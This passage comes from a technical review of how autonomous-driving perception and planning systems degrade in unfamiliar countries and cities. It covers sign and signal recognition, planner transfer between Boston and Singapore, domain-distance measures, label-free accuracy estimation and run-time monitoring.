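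- Grounding DINO, which searches for objects named in a text query, scored 13 without any training on these images. Being able to ask for an "auto-rickshaw" by name is therefore not enough to find one reliably.

By comparison, a detector trained on fewer than 3,000 of the expert-labelled images scored 70.3 on other images from the same set. Training on local images evidently helps a great deal, but labelling them at scale takes work. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that 565 students drew 1.8 million boxes for an earlier release from the same camera network. None of these scores measures how a car would perform in Bengaluru, because the car's cameras would see the traffic from much lower down.

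### Signs with the same meaning and a different design

A misread sign is harder to recover from than a mislabelled truck, because there may be no obstacle to make the car stop. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* that cameras are the main sensors for reading signs and signals, while lidar and radar usually supply only supporting information. Maps can sometimes help, as in speed assistance that combines signs with map data.

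The rules behind traffic signs vary less between countries than the signs' designs. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) looked for signs or markings in six other countries with the same meanings as 34 signs from the Russian traffic code. They found matches for all 34 in Turkey, 97% in Britain, 94% in Italy, 91% in Germany and China, and 84% in France. In principle, a developer can often keep the rule and replace only the sign design.

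A familiar sign shape can have a different meaning in another country. Japan's stop sign is an inverted triangle, which means "give way" in much of the world. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes in six countries, without naming the country. On questions about what the scene showed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0% for the United States, 90.2% for India and 16.4% for Japan. The score for Japan rose to 82.4% when the researchers added the relevant local rule to each question. They conclude that the models often detected the sign but did not connect it with the Japanese rule.

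The rise probably overstates how well the models interpret the images, because the rule can reveal much of the answer. Another model, InternVL3-8B, scored 65.5% across all question types with the rule but no image, and 61.0% with the image but no rule. All the models were small, openly available and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

Recognising the country did not ensure the right answer. InternVL3 identified India from its auto-rickshaws but still described the country's school-warning sign as a yellow diamond. A similar tendency could lead a model to report things that are not there. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of 500 Bangladeshi road images, marks scenes where a model might wrongly assume lane markings, crossings or signals. It tests whether models recognise that risk, not how often they wrongly report these features.

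### How well classifiers recognise foreign signs

The newest large test of sign recognition alone is encouraging. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million sign images in 454 categories from around the world. For each national test set, they removed that dataset and all other images from its region before training. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, still averaged 89.0% across ten test sets, and CLIP, a model first trained to match images with captions, averaged 93.5%.

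Results were much worse when the training signs came from only two countries. In *TSCLIP*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained models on Chinese and Slovenian signs and tested them on 46 common categories of signs from other countries. Their method, also called TSCLIP, adds descriptions of signs and rules during training and repeatedly blends the new model with the original CLIP. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

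| Tested on signs from | ResNet50, two countries | TSCLIP, two countries | ResNet50, other regions worldwide | CLIP, other regions worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60.0 | 87.1 | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| Iran | 67.8 | 88.8 | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| Turkey | 33.1 | 72.3 | 90.2 | 97.7 |
| United States | 21.2 | 53.7 | 90.7 | 95.5 |

The two studies use different categories, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that a wide range of training signs matters more than the choice of model. A classifier trained on signs from many countries can learn that "stop" may appear in several scripts and "no overtaking" in several designs. The choice of countries also matters. ResNet50 averaged 65% on the remaining datasets when trained on Russian and American signs, compared with 52% when trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs.

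Both studies used cropped images, so they would not count a sign missed in the full scene as an error. Their list of categories is also far from complete. *SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025) used 303 regulatory signs from Ohio's manual alone. Its system describes a sign in words, retrieves similar official designs from a database and has a language model choose among them. A new jurisdiction would need new reference designs but no labelled photographs.

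Reading a sign correctly is useful only if the planner acts on it. Smirnova and colleagues tested standard planners in simulation without giving them explicit access to traffic rules. The planners obeyed the sign and also reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of tests. One planner's success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3% after the researchers gave it the signs as inputs and trained it on examples of compliant driving.

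### Signals that flash, hang differently or go dark

Traffic signals differ in housing, mounting and sequence. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a German dataset whose labels record whether a signal is horizontal or vertical, how many lamps it has, and whether it shows an arrow. The labelled states include "off" and "red-yellow". Red and yellow appear together before green in Germany, a combination American signals do not use. Mounting can also vary within a country. *An Indian Roads Dataset for Supported and Suspended Traffic Lights Detection* (2022) covers two cities that mount their signals differently, and has a separate label for timers.

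Cross-country scores are harder to find for signals than for signs. *VALUE* (2020) compares results within the United States. Its detector, trained on suburban Californian images, found 90% of the signals in similar images and 85% in images from San Francisco and New York. In those two cities, the average IoU was 0.45, so a typical box would fail at a threshold of 0.5. The cameras differed as well as the streets, and the test did not cover foreign signal designs or sequences.

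A detector can misread flashing signals if it has no label for an unlit lamp. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student competition car whose detector had only two classes, red and green. Its software treated a signal as flashing if it appeared red between 35% and 65% of the time, but the detector's output was close to random when the lamp was off. Suppose a flashing red lamp is lit half the time and the detector also labels half of the unlit frames red. The signal then appears red 75% of the time, so the software treats it as a steady red. The team concluded that "off" should have been a separate class. The meaning of a flashing signal also varies by place. In Austria, a flashing green means the green phase is ending, while in British Columbia it marks a signal that pedestrians control.

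Mistaking a red signal for green is much more dangerous than missing a signal if the car knows where to expect one, because it can treat the missing signal as red. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses a detector whose errors were mostly missed signals and which seldom confused red with green. It proposes a separate safety claim for how often the system mistakes red for green. Zeus took a similarly cautious approach and assumed every signal was red until all the relevant ones appeared green.

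That default depends on a map of the signals, which a car may lack in a new place. It also fails when a signal loses power, as happened in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but a car that assumes red will wait indefinitely unless it has a separate rule for dark signals. The Zeus team added a timer to limit the wait, but a timer alone cannot distinguish a dead signal from a working red one that the camera has failed to detect.

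## What changes when road layout and driving customs differ?

A driving system can label everything around it correctly and still drive badly in a new city, because the road layout or other drivers' behaviour differs from what it was designed or trained for. In simulation, a policy (a model that chooses a vehicle's next movement) trained to imitate Boston drivers reached its goal in only 42% of Singapore scenarios. After practising on a map of Singapore, with no examples of local driving to copy, it reached its goal in over 90%. The change from right-hand to left-hand traffic explained little of the original failure.

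### A right turn in Singapore

A car developed in Boston can turn right there by following the kerb, without crossing an oncoming lane, but at a junction in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a right turn cuts across oncoming traffic.

The first errors may come from how the car represents the road. Some cars carry a detailed lane map, while others use camera images to predict lanes, road edges and their connections as they drive. A prediction model learns the usual features of its training roads, such as lane widths and where turning lanes begin. In Singapore, a model trained in Boston may place a faint lane line where a Boston road would have one, or connect the car's lane to the wrong exit. Test scores may not reveal this weakness if the test reuses the training streets.

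Forecasts of other road users' movements can also go wrong. In Boston, oncoming cars pass on the left, so where traffic keeps left, a model trained there may predict that an oncoming car passing normally on the right is about to swerve across the road.

Many planners learn by imitating how recorded drivers moved in similar situations, including which gaps they accepted and which lane they turned into. On an unfamiliar layout, a small error can take the car to a position that none of those drivers was ever in. The planner's next choice is then less reliable, and the errors build up.

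### Forecasts and plans in unseen cities

*UniTraj* (2024), a framework for comparing models that forecast vehicle paths, reports that the models lost considerable accuracy on new datasets or in new cities. Larger and more varied training data helped.

For planners, the main evidence comes from nuPlan, a dataset recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes a test of UrbanDriver, a planner trained only on Las Vegas data. In the other cities, its score fell by 53.8% in open-loop testing, which compares the planned path with the one the recorded driver took. In closed-loop testing, the simulator moves the car along its own plan, so early mistakes affect everything afterwards. UrbanDriver's closed-loop score fell by 35.1% when other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and by 41.5% when they reacted to the car.

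Some of that loss may reflect how hard each city is to drive in. The planner in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), which adjusts to local driving behaviour, scored over 97% in Las Vegas and 92% in Pittsburgh. But that five-point difference is small compared with UrbanDriver's losses.

Open-loop results can also improve while closed-loop driving gets worse. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on three nuPlan cities and tested it in the fourth. In Singapore, the planned paths' maximum distance from the line of the starting lane fell from an average of 8.64 metres to 5.60. But the closed-loop score also fell, from 0.858 to 0.598, and the car stayed within the drivable area less often. A planned path can stay close to that line by barely moving, or by going straight where the road bends.

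The same measure roughly indicates which layouts are difficult. Li and colleagues trained another planner on four areas, all with paired opposing lanes, and tested it on three unfamiliar Japanese maps. The average deviation was under 5 metres on a research campus and in a suburb, but 31.9 metres in an open park without that lane pattern. Further training on the original roads, with lanes rotated, bent or missing a boundary, helped reduce the park figure to 11.1 metres.

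### Practising on a map

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used a map to replace local driving examples. Their method, NOMAD, has four parts:

1. **Imitation.** The researchers trained a policy on 3,200 nine-second recordings from Boston. Ten times a second, it receives the car's own speed and goal, the positions and movements of nearby vehicles, and the surrounding lanes and road edges. It then chooses a small change in position and heading.
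2. **Scenario generation.** They took 3,200 map segments from Singapore and placed vehicles on the lanes at random, each with a starting speed and a goal. Eight versions of each segment gave 25,600 scenarios.
3. **Self-play.** Copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles in a simulator. Each vehicle gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Reinforcement learning made the choices that led to higher scores more likely.
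4. **A penalty for departing from the original policy.** Without this, the policy could learn to reach its goals in ways that no human driver would.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the Boston policy π₀ gives action a the probability π₀(a), and the new policy π gives it π(a), then

D(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a) ln[π₀(a)/π(a)]

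Training maximizes the reinforcement-learning objective minus 0.08 times the average of D over the drive. Suppose the Boston policy chooses one manoeuvre 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Changing the split to 40/60 gives D = 0.33, while changing it to 1/99 gives D = 3.19. The penalty is therefore small for a shift in preferences but large for almost abandoning a common Boston habit, so the policy will do the latter only where the gain on the new map outweighs the penalty.

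The table gives results for 800 Singapore scenarios. Success means coming within 2 metres of the goal in nine seconds, even with collisions on the way. Realism measures how closely features such as speed, spacing and distance from the road edge match those of recorded Singapore drivers.

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.679 |
| Imitates Boston drivers, Singapore map mirrored | 44.0% | 0.676 |
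| Imitates Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore, no imitation | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD, best versions | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers, movements rounded to the policy's steps | 88.3% | 0.806 |

A typical NOMAD version with a success rate above 90% scored about 0.765 for realism. Self-play without imitation reached its goals even more often, but its speeds and accelerations were less like those of human drivers.

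The rise in success rate from 42% to over 90% overstates how much the move to Singapore lowered performance. A policy that imitated Singapore drivers succeeded only 55% of the time, so the move lowered success by about 13 points. The rest of the gain came from adding practice to a weak form of training. Policies that practised in Boston did much worse in Singapore than those that practised on Singapore's map, so where they practised still mattered. Adding 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers to the training improved only modestly on NOMAD.

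The method did use some local information. The researchers estimated traffic density and speed limits from the Singapore recordings, though a company could get these from traffic sensors and road signs. All the Singapore scenarios came from one district, so the tests and the training maps covered the same streets.

The policy receives maps and vehicle positions rather than images, so unfamiliar trucks, signs or lighting cannot explain its failures. The experiment tests the effects of road layout and driving behaviour separately from those of vision. A real car would also make perception errors.

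### How much does the side of the road matter?

*Towards learning-based planning* attributes UrbanDriver's worst result, in Singapore, to left-hand traffic. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tested that explanation on their own policy by mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic kept right. This recovered less than 2 of the 13 points lost. Mirroring Boston for a Singapore-trained policy raised its success rate only from 36.7% to 38.2%.

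The failures suggest why. In 36.0% of the Singapore scenarios, the Boston policy left the road and missed its goal, partly because Singapore's lanes are often narrower. Only 3.9% of scenarios ended in a failure involving a collision. Driving on the wrong side caused some of these, including a head-on crash after 3.3 seconds, so a change of driving side may matter more for safety than its effect on the success rate suggests.

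Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, found that a policy does not have to learn to drive on a fixed side of the road. They trained policies by self-play, without imitation, while varying vehicle sizes, handling and rewards. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, compared with 0.748 for one whose training maps included Singapore. The safety score, which checks driving direction, was also high there.

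This seems to conflict with the poor results of Boston self-play in the NOMAD study. One possible reason is that *TerraZero* penalizes driving against the lane direction, while NOMAD's reward does not. A policy that learns to follow whatever lane direction the map gives also has less to unlearn than NOMAD's, which starts by imitating Boston drivers and is trained with a penalty that preserves some of their habits.

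*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) tested whether mirrored American images could train a camera-based steering model to drive on the left. Mirrored images alone misled the model, but mirroring followed by fine-tuning worked much better. Mirroring also reverses the lettering on signs and cannot reproduce another country's road designs.

### From images to actions

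Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied transfer with images in *ScenePilot-4K*, using 3,847 hours of online driving video from 63 countries and regions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to describe scenes, locate road users and plan the next three seconds of driving. They trained one version on data from many regions, one on data from China alone, and one on data only from countries with right-hand traffic. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

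| Trained on | Tested on | Scene understanding | Spatial perception | Motion planning | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many regions | Many regions | 89.2 | 74.5 | 51.2 | 29.5 |
| China | Europe | 87.4 | 73.9 | 57.6 | 12.7 |
| China | Japan and Korea | 86.0 | 73.7 | 57.4 | 12.8 |
| China | United States | 87.3 | 74.6 | 59.7 | 11.7 |
| China | Other countries | 85.4 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 12.7 |
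| Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic | 89.2 | 75.1 | 58.5 | 11.0 |

Scores for scene understanding and spatial perception hardly changed, but the score for choosing an action, which is one part of the planning score, fell by more than half. It measures how often the model correctly predicts whether the car will speed up, brake or hold its speed, and whether it will turn left, turn right or go straight. If both predictions must be right, random guessing among the nine combinations would score about 11%. The researchers conclude that choosing an action depends more on local conventions than predicting a short path does.

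The table only partly supports that conclusion. The overall planning score rose in every transfer test because the predicted positions scored better. For average position error, the model trained on many regions scored 53, and the model trained in China scored between 75 and 85 abroad. The choice-of-action score fell to nearly the same level everywhere, but the loss would probably vary more between, say, Europe and Japan if local conventions were the main cause. Differences between the sets of test clips may have affected both results. The tests were also open-loop, and other models generated most of the labels.

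A simulator allows tighter control. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained a camera-driven agent in two virtual towns and tested it in two others, with the same weather and no other traffic. The basic agent completed 5.3% of runs in one new town and 33.4% in the other. Their best method also trained the agent to predict the content of future images and to ignore clues about which town it was in. With that training, the agent completed 36.6% and 85.6% of runs, respectively.

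The experiment was designed to isolate road layout, but it did not fully separate layout from vision. Random changes to brightness, contrast and blur during training alone raised the basic agent's results to 29.5% and 80.0%, so much of its failure came from relying on fine visual details of the training towns.

### Customs that a map does not show

Two junctions can have the same lanes and signals but different customs. *NuPlan* (2021) notes that Pittsburgh has its own order of precedence for left turns. The first driver waiting to turn left there often goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic. A forecasting model trained elsewhere would predict that this driver will wait. *NuPlan* also mentions Boston's double parking and the busy pick-up points outside Las Vegas casinos.

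NOMAD cannot learn the Pittsburgh custom from a map. Its vehicles practise with copies of themselves, so they can reach their goals without meeting a driver who turns first. When the researchers made the other vehicles replay recorded human paths, the policy's success rate fell but stayed well above the original Boston policy's. They suggest that some merges and give-way decisions had worked during training only because the other vehicles cooperated.

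Self-play can also produce safe behaviour that breaks a local rule. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a self-play policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests. But in 71% of the pedestrian-crossing tests, it yielded by driving over the crossing behind the pedestrian. Local law determines whether a driver may do that or must wait until the crossing is clear, and a reward for avoiding collisions does not teach the policy which rule applies.

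### When the map is wrong or old

The Boston policy kept leaving the road in Singapore even though its input included a map of the city, so a good map is not enough for a policy that has learned only one city's roads. Practice on that map cut the share of scenarios in which the policy left the road and missed its goal from 36.0% to 0.9%. *TerraZero* suggests that sufficiently varied practice elsewhere can achieve much the same result. In simulation, an accurate map and the right training therefore remove most of the problem of unfamiliar layouts, but not the problem of unfamiliar customs.

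Both methods depend on what the map contains. Singapore's map did not mark kerbside parking, so NOMAD's generated scenarios rarely included realistic rows of parked cars. The policy sometimes drove so cautiously near such rows that it ran out of time. It also drove erratically in car parks missing from the map. Wu and colleagues found errors in road edges after converting maps of Boston and Pittsburgh for their simulator. In those cities, the simulator flagged even recorded human drivers as off the road several times as often as in other places. A policy trained on such a map may learn to avoid usable road.

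An outdated map can be more dangerous than an incomplete one. If a city makes a two-way street one-way but the map still shows a lane in each direction, a policy trained to follow mapped lanes could drive into oncoming traffic. More training on the old map would reinforce the mistake. The car's cameras might detect new signs or arrows, but the car needs a rule for when to trust them over the map, and its camera models are more likely to be wrong in an unfamiliar city. A newer map solves the problem only after someone has recorded the change and the car has downloaded it.

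## How is domain shift measured before a system is deployed?

Before a driving system enters a new city, its developer can measure how much the local data differ from the training data, how much accuracy falls, and how much risk rises. These can change separately. A camera with a warmer colour balance alters every image but may leave accuracy unchanged. Germany's yellow roadworks lines hardly change the images, but they change which markings the system should follow. A detector that misses 1% of motorcycles everywhere will miss four times as many in a city with four times the motorcycles, so risk rises even though accuracy stays the same.

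### Telling two cities apart

One way to compare two sets of images is to train a classifier to tell them apart. In the procedure that *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes, researchers label every source image 0 and every target image 1, train a classifier on some of them, and measure its error e on the rest. The distance between the datasets is then

d = 2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, while a perfect classifier gives the maximum distance of 2. If the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 held-out images wrong, its error is 0.1 and the distance is 1.6. The method is cheap because nobody has to label cars or pedestrians. But *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out that the scale has no natural threshold between "similar" and "dissimilar".

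Other distances compare features, the numbers that a neural network computes from each image. The Fréchet distance uses only their averages and how they vary. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its square is

(μ_S − μ_T)² + (σ_S − σ_T)²

If a feature has means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 in two cities, the Fréchet distance is (2 − 5)² + (1 − 2)² = 10. This calculation uses only the means and standard deviations, so it misses other differences between the distributions. Suppose a feature is always −1 or +1, equally often, in one city, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the other. The Fréchet distance is zero because both distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, even though they have different shapes.

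Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect that difference. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two examples, usually from 1 for identical features down towards 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

Here s and s′ are random source examples, t and t′ are random target examples, and E denotes an average. The result is positive if examples resemble others from their own city more than those from the other city. The result also depends on how quickly the kernel's score falls with distance, so researchers often combine several kernel settings.

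All these distances can be large for reasons that do not matter to driving. A classifier might separate Boston from Singapore by the trees, the shop lettering or a tint in the lens. In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to name the city from the internal activations of three vision-language models that plan a car's path. The classifiers were over 95% accurate at every layer, equivalent to a distance above 1.8, so their accuracy did not help identify which layers caused the planning errors.

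The researchers replaced activations from a Singapore scene with those from a similar Boston scene and measured how far the planned path moved. The effect varied greatly between layers. When they used the city classifiers rather than this test to choose which layers to adapt, the gap in error between the two cities was 0.24 to 0.31 metres larger.

### What a distance implies about error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that connects distance with error. For a model h that answers yes or no, chosen from a class H of possible models, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

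ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d̂ + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m] + λ

- **ε_T(h) and ε_S(h)** are the model's error rates in the target and source domains.
- **d̂** is a distance measured on unlabelled samples. For any two models in H, compare how often they disagree on the source sample with how often they disagree on the target sample. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair produces.
- **The square-root term** allows for having only m unlabelled examples from each domain. The number v, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the models in H are.
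- **λ** is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single model in H can achieve.

The bound seldom gives a usable number. If the source error is 5% and the distance is 1.6, the first two terms are 0.05 + 0.8, so the bound is at least 85% before the other terms are added. The sampling term is far larger for a flexible network. With v and m both at one million, it exceeds 21, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1.

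A developer also cannot calculate λ without labels from the new city. Local rules can make λ large, although Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small. In the extreme case, every image looks the same in both places but has the opposite label, so the distance is 0 and λ is 1. The distance is also a worst case over all the models in H, while the developer wants to know about one of them.

The theorem is more useful as a warning that a small distance between the images from two places is reassuring only if one model could answer correctly in both.

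### Measuring accuracy with local labels

The most direct test is to label a random sample of local data and run the model on it. If a detector finds 900 of 1,000 independently sampled pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 88% to 92%. Independent samples are hard to get from video, since a car waiting at a crossing may record the same pedestrian in a hundred frames, which together provide little more information than one frame.

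The difference between the source and target scores can also mislead anyone who doesn't check the scores themselves. Cui and colleagues tested the planner LFM2-VL after training it in Boston. Its average position error in Singapore was 4.51 metres, 2.55 more than in Boston. When they then trained the model only to reduce the MMD between its features in the two cities, the gap shrank to 1.65 metres, but the error in Singapore more than doubled, to 9.66. The gap shrank because the error in Boston rose even more. Their own method reduced the Singapore error to 4.25 metres but widened the gap to 3.15, because planning in Boston improved more than in Singapore.

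### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling images from every candidate city is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. The simplest estimate is the average confidence over the new images, so an average of 0.8 suggests 80% accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) adjusts the scores first. It adjusts each class separately because a single adjustment works poorly when some classes are rare. The study used medical images, but some classes are also rare in driving data.

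*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) uses a confidence threshold instead. If a classifier is 90% accurate on labelled source images, the threshold is set so that its confidence exceeds it on 90% of those images. Suppose that threshold is 0.7. If the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 78% of images from the new city, its estimated accuracy there is 78%. In the paper's tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The paper also proves that no such method can work for every kind of shift, because identifying the accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible model.

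Detectors are harder to assess because confidence in a box's label is only a partial guide to whether the box is in the right place. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) also uses the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector normally discards. Many confident candidates around a confident final box suggest a correct detection. Candidates that closely match an unconfident final box suggest that the detector is repeatedly placing boxes where there is no object.

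The researchers turned these patterns into two scores, fitted a linear formula for mAP on altered copies of several datasets, and then applied it to an unaltered dataset they had left out. Across ten vehicle datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, the typical error was 4.6 mAP points, compared with 9.3 for average confidence and 9.2 for the threshold method. Most of the true scores lay between 0 and 40, so an estimate with that much error would still reveal a collapse in mAP in a new city but could miss a moderate loss.

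All these estimates assume that confidence falls when accuracy does. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers to recognise broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others, much as a detector trained on European buses might meet an African minibus. Accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points, but confidence fell by only 2 to 16. On man-made objects, for example, one network's accuracy dropped from 84% to 45% while its average confidence dropped from 88% to 72%. A developer who relied on that confidence would overestimate accuracy by 27 points.

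For the same loss of accuracy, image corruption such as blur or fog lowered confidence by an average of 17 points, compared with 10 for unfamiliar subtypes. A formula fitted on corrupted images, like one version of Yoo and colleagues' formula, may therefore underestimate the accuracy loss caused by unfamiliar vehicles. Recalibrating on the familiar subtypes reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly found that calibration methods based on source data overestimate accuracy in the target domain.

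Confidence scores also can't reveal objects that a detector misses entirely. If a detector treats every auto-rickshaw as background, it draws no box around it and so gives no low score that would expose the error. Someone still has to look at local images to find these misses.

### Streets that appear in both training and test data

A model can also score well because its training data included the test streets. This problem is especially serious in online map construction, in which a model draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings from the car's current sensor data. Unlike road users, the road layout stays the same between visits, so a model can recognise a place and reproduce the map it learned there.

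*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that 79% of validation samples in nuScenes and 45% in Argoverse 2 lay within 5 metres of a training sample. The researchers split both datasets again so that training and test streets were separate, then retrained several models. The table shows results for one of them, MapTRv2. For mAP here, a predicted line counts as correct if it lies close enough to the true one, with thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

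| Where the test streets were | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Often the same as the training streets | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Separate streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Other districts (nuScenes) or cities (Argoverse 2) | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, the score falls by 51 points between the first and last rows, but about 46 of those points are lost when the model moves to different streets in the same cities. Comparing only those two rows would therefore overstate the effect of the new districts. On Argoverse 2, which covers more than three times the area, moving to new streets and moving to new cities each lower the score by about 10 points.

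The test streets differ between rows, so some may be harder. But another experiment also suggests memorisation. Using four times as many training frames from the same nuScenes drives raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original test, but by at most 0.7 points on separate streets. Models trained on the original split also drew road edges and lane dividers that trucks or barriers hid from the cameras.

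*AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) avoided retraining by splitting one model's test results according to whether its training data covered the street. The model scored 87.2 on covered nuScenes streets and 54.0 on uncovered ones. When it mapped a larger area around the car, the scores were 90.1 and 39.3. The uncovered groups were small, with 283 and 202 of 6,019 samples, and the model also receives aerial images, which are identical every time the car visits a place.

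Separating training and test streets takes care. *MapLightning* (2026) found that an earlier attempt on nuScenes still left a 2.1% overlap, and used the cleaner division from the 2023 study. A review, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes an automatic check that can find near-duplicate images by comparing their compact fingerprints. However, the same street may have a very different fingerprint at night, so recorded positions are a safer guide.

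### When a swapped axis looks like a foreign city

Datasets also differ in how they record positions. In nuScenes, as Cui and colleagues use it, a car's forward direction is the y-axis, while in Argoverse 2 it is the x-axis. A planner trained on one convention will appear to drive sideways in data that uses the other.

They show this in a scene from Miami. The car travelled 27 metres forward in three seconds, but the planner without adaptation placed it 15 metres to the side. The reported error at the final point was 31.1 metres, close to the √(27² + 15²) = 30.9 metres implied by those distances. If the planner had placed the car 15 metres forward instead, the error would have been about 12 metres.

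Miami's roads did not cause the planner to use the wrong axis, although Cui and colleagues present the scene as an illustration of domain shift between cities. The scene comes from a test of transfer from Pittsburgh to Miami. Both cities are in Argoverse 2, so a planner trained only on the Pittsburgh data should have learned the right axis convention. The researchers chose the scene partly because their method improved it so much, so it doesn't show how much of the average error has the same cause.

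A developer can catch this mistake by testing a planner that just continues straight ahead at the current speed before testing a trained one. If the simple planner also does far worse on the new dataset, the developer should check the axes and units before attributing the drop to the new city. Labelling rules need a similar check.

### From accuracy to risk

Safety engineers, as Abrecht and colleagues note, commonly calculate risk as exposure, meaning how often a situation occurs, multiplied by severity. For a perception error, the calculation also needs the chance of failure in each encounter:

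risk per kilometre = encounters per kilometre × chance of failure × severity

In a new city, more motorcycles can mean more encounters, unfamiliar designs can raise the chance of failure, and faster traffic can make a collision worse. Because average precision (AP) does not account for danger, it may not reflect the change that matters most. If a detector's failure rate at a rare and dangerous junction rises from 0.1% to 1%, the risk there increases tenfold, but AP may not change noticeably.

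The difficulty with rare situations is collecting enough of them. Suppose a system has a chance p of failing in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 3,000 encounters can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. With one failure, the same bound requires about 4,750 encounters.

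An American driving system, for example, would have to learn to follow Germany's yellow roadworks lines. If a car passed such a site every 500 kilometres (an illustrative figure), collecting 3,000 encounters would take 1.5 million kilometres of driving. Twenty test cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would need more than a year.

Even a perfect result might not be good enough. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving the same daily distance would meet roadworks 400 times a day. If the cars failed once per 1,000 encounters, one of them would follow the wrong line every two or three days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the car or another driver recovers, and on the safety standard the developer must meet.

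The encounters are also unlikely to be independent. If the test cars passed the same 30 sites 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on a site's layout, the developer has tested closer to 30 cases than 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 site in 10. Simulation can supply more layouts, but it helps only as far as the simulated lines, lighting and traffic resemble the real ones. Retrained software may also fail where the old version did not, so the developer cannot simply count earlier encounters as tests of the new version.

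The same arithmetic applies to situations nobody thought to list. If reviewers find no such situation in 3,000 independently chosen kilometres of local driving, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 kilometre in 1,000 contains one. The fleet of 1,000 cars could still encounter up to 200 of them a day, and alarms that run while the cars drive would have to detect them.

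## Can a vehicle tell that it has entered unfamiliar conditions?

A vehicle can often detect that it is in an unfamiliar city or that a strange object is lying on the road, but usually with many false alarms. Detecting whether the unfamiliar conditions have caused an error is harder. Run-time monitors are designed to detect both while the car drives. Most compute a score for each new input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

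### Checking the operational design domain

The simplest monitor compares the car's position, the weather and the road type with the operational design domain (ODD). A car designed for dry motorways in one country can check its satellite position against a boundary, read its rain sensor and look up the road type on a map. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks usually follow fixed rules, so engineers can verify them.

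A position check can catch changes that don't show up in an image. Germany's yellow roadworks lines resemble ordinary markings in the images used to train an American model, but a position check can raise an alarm when the car crosses the border. The check covers only conditions that someone has listed and the car can measure. Dario and colleagues built such a monitor for software that finds runways in images taken from landing aircraft. It checked the aircraft's position and angle, but not the weather, because the dataset had no weather records.

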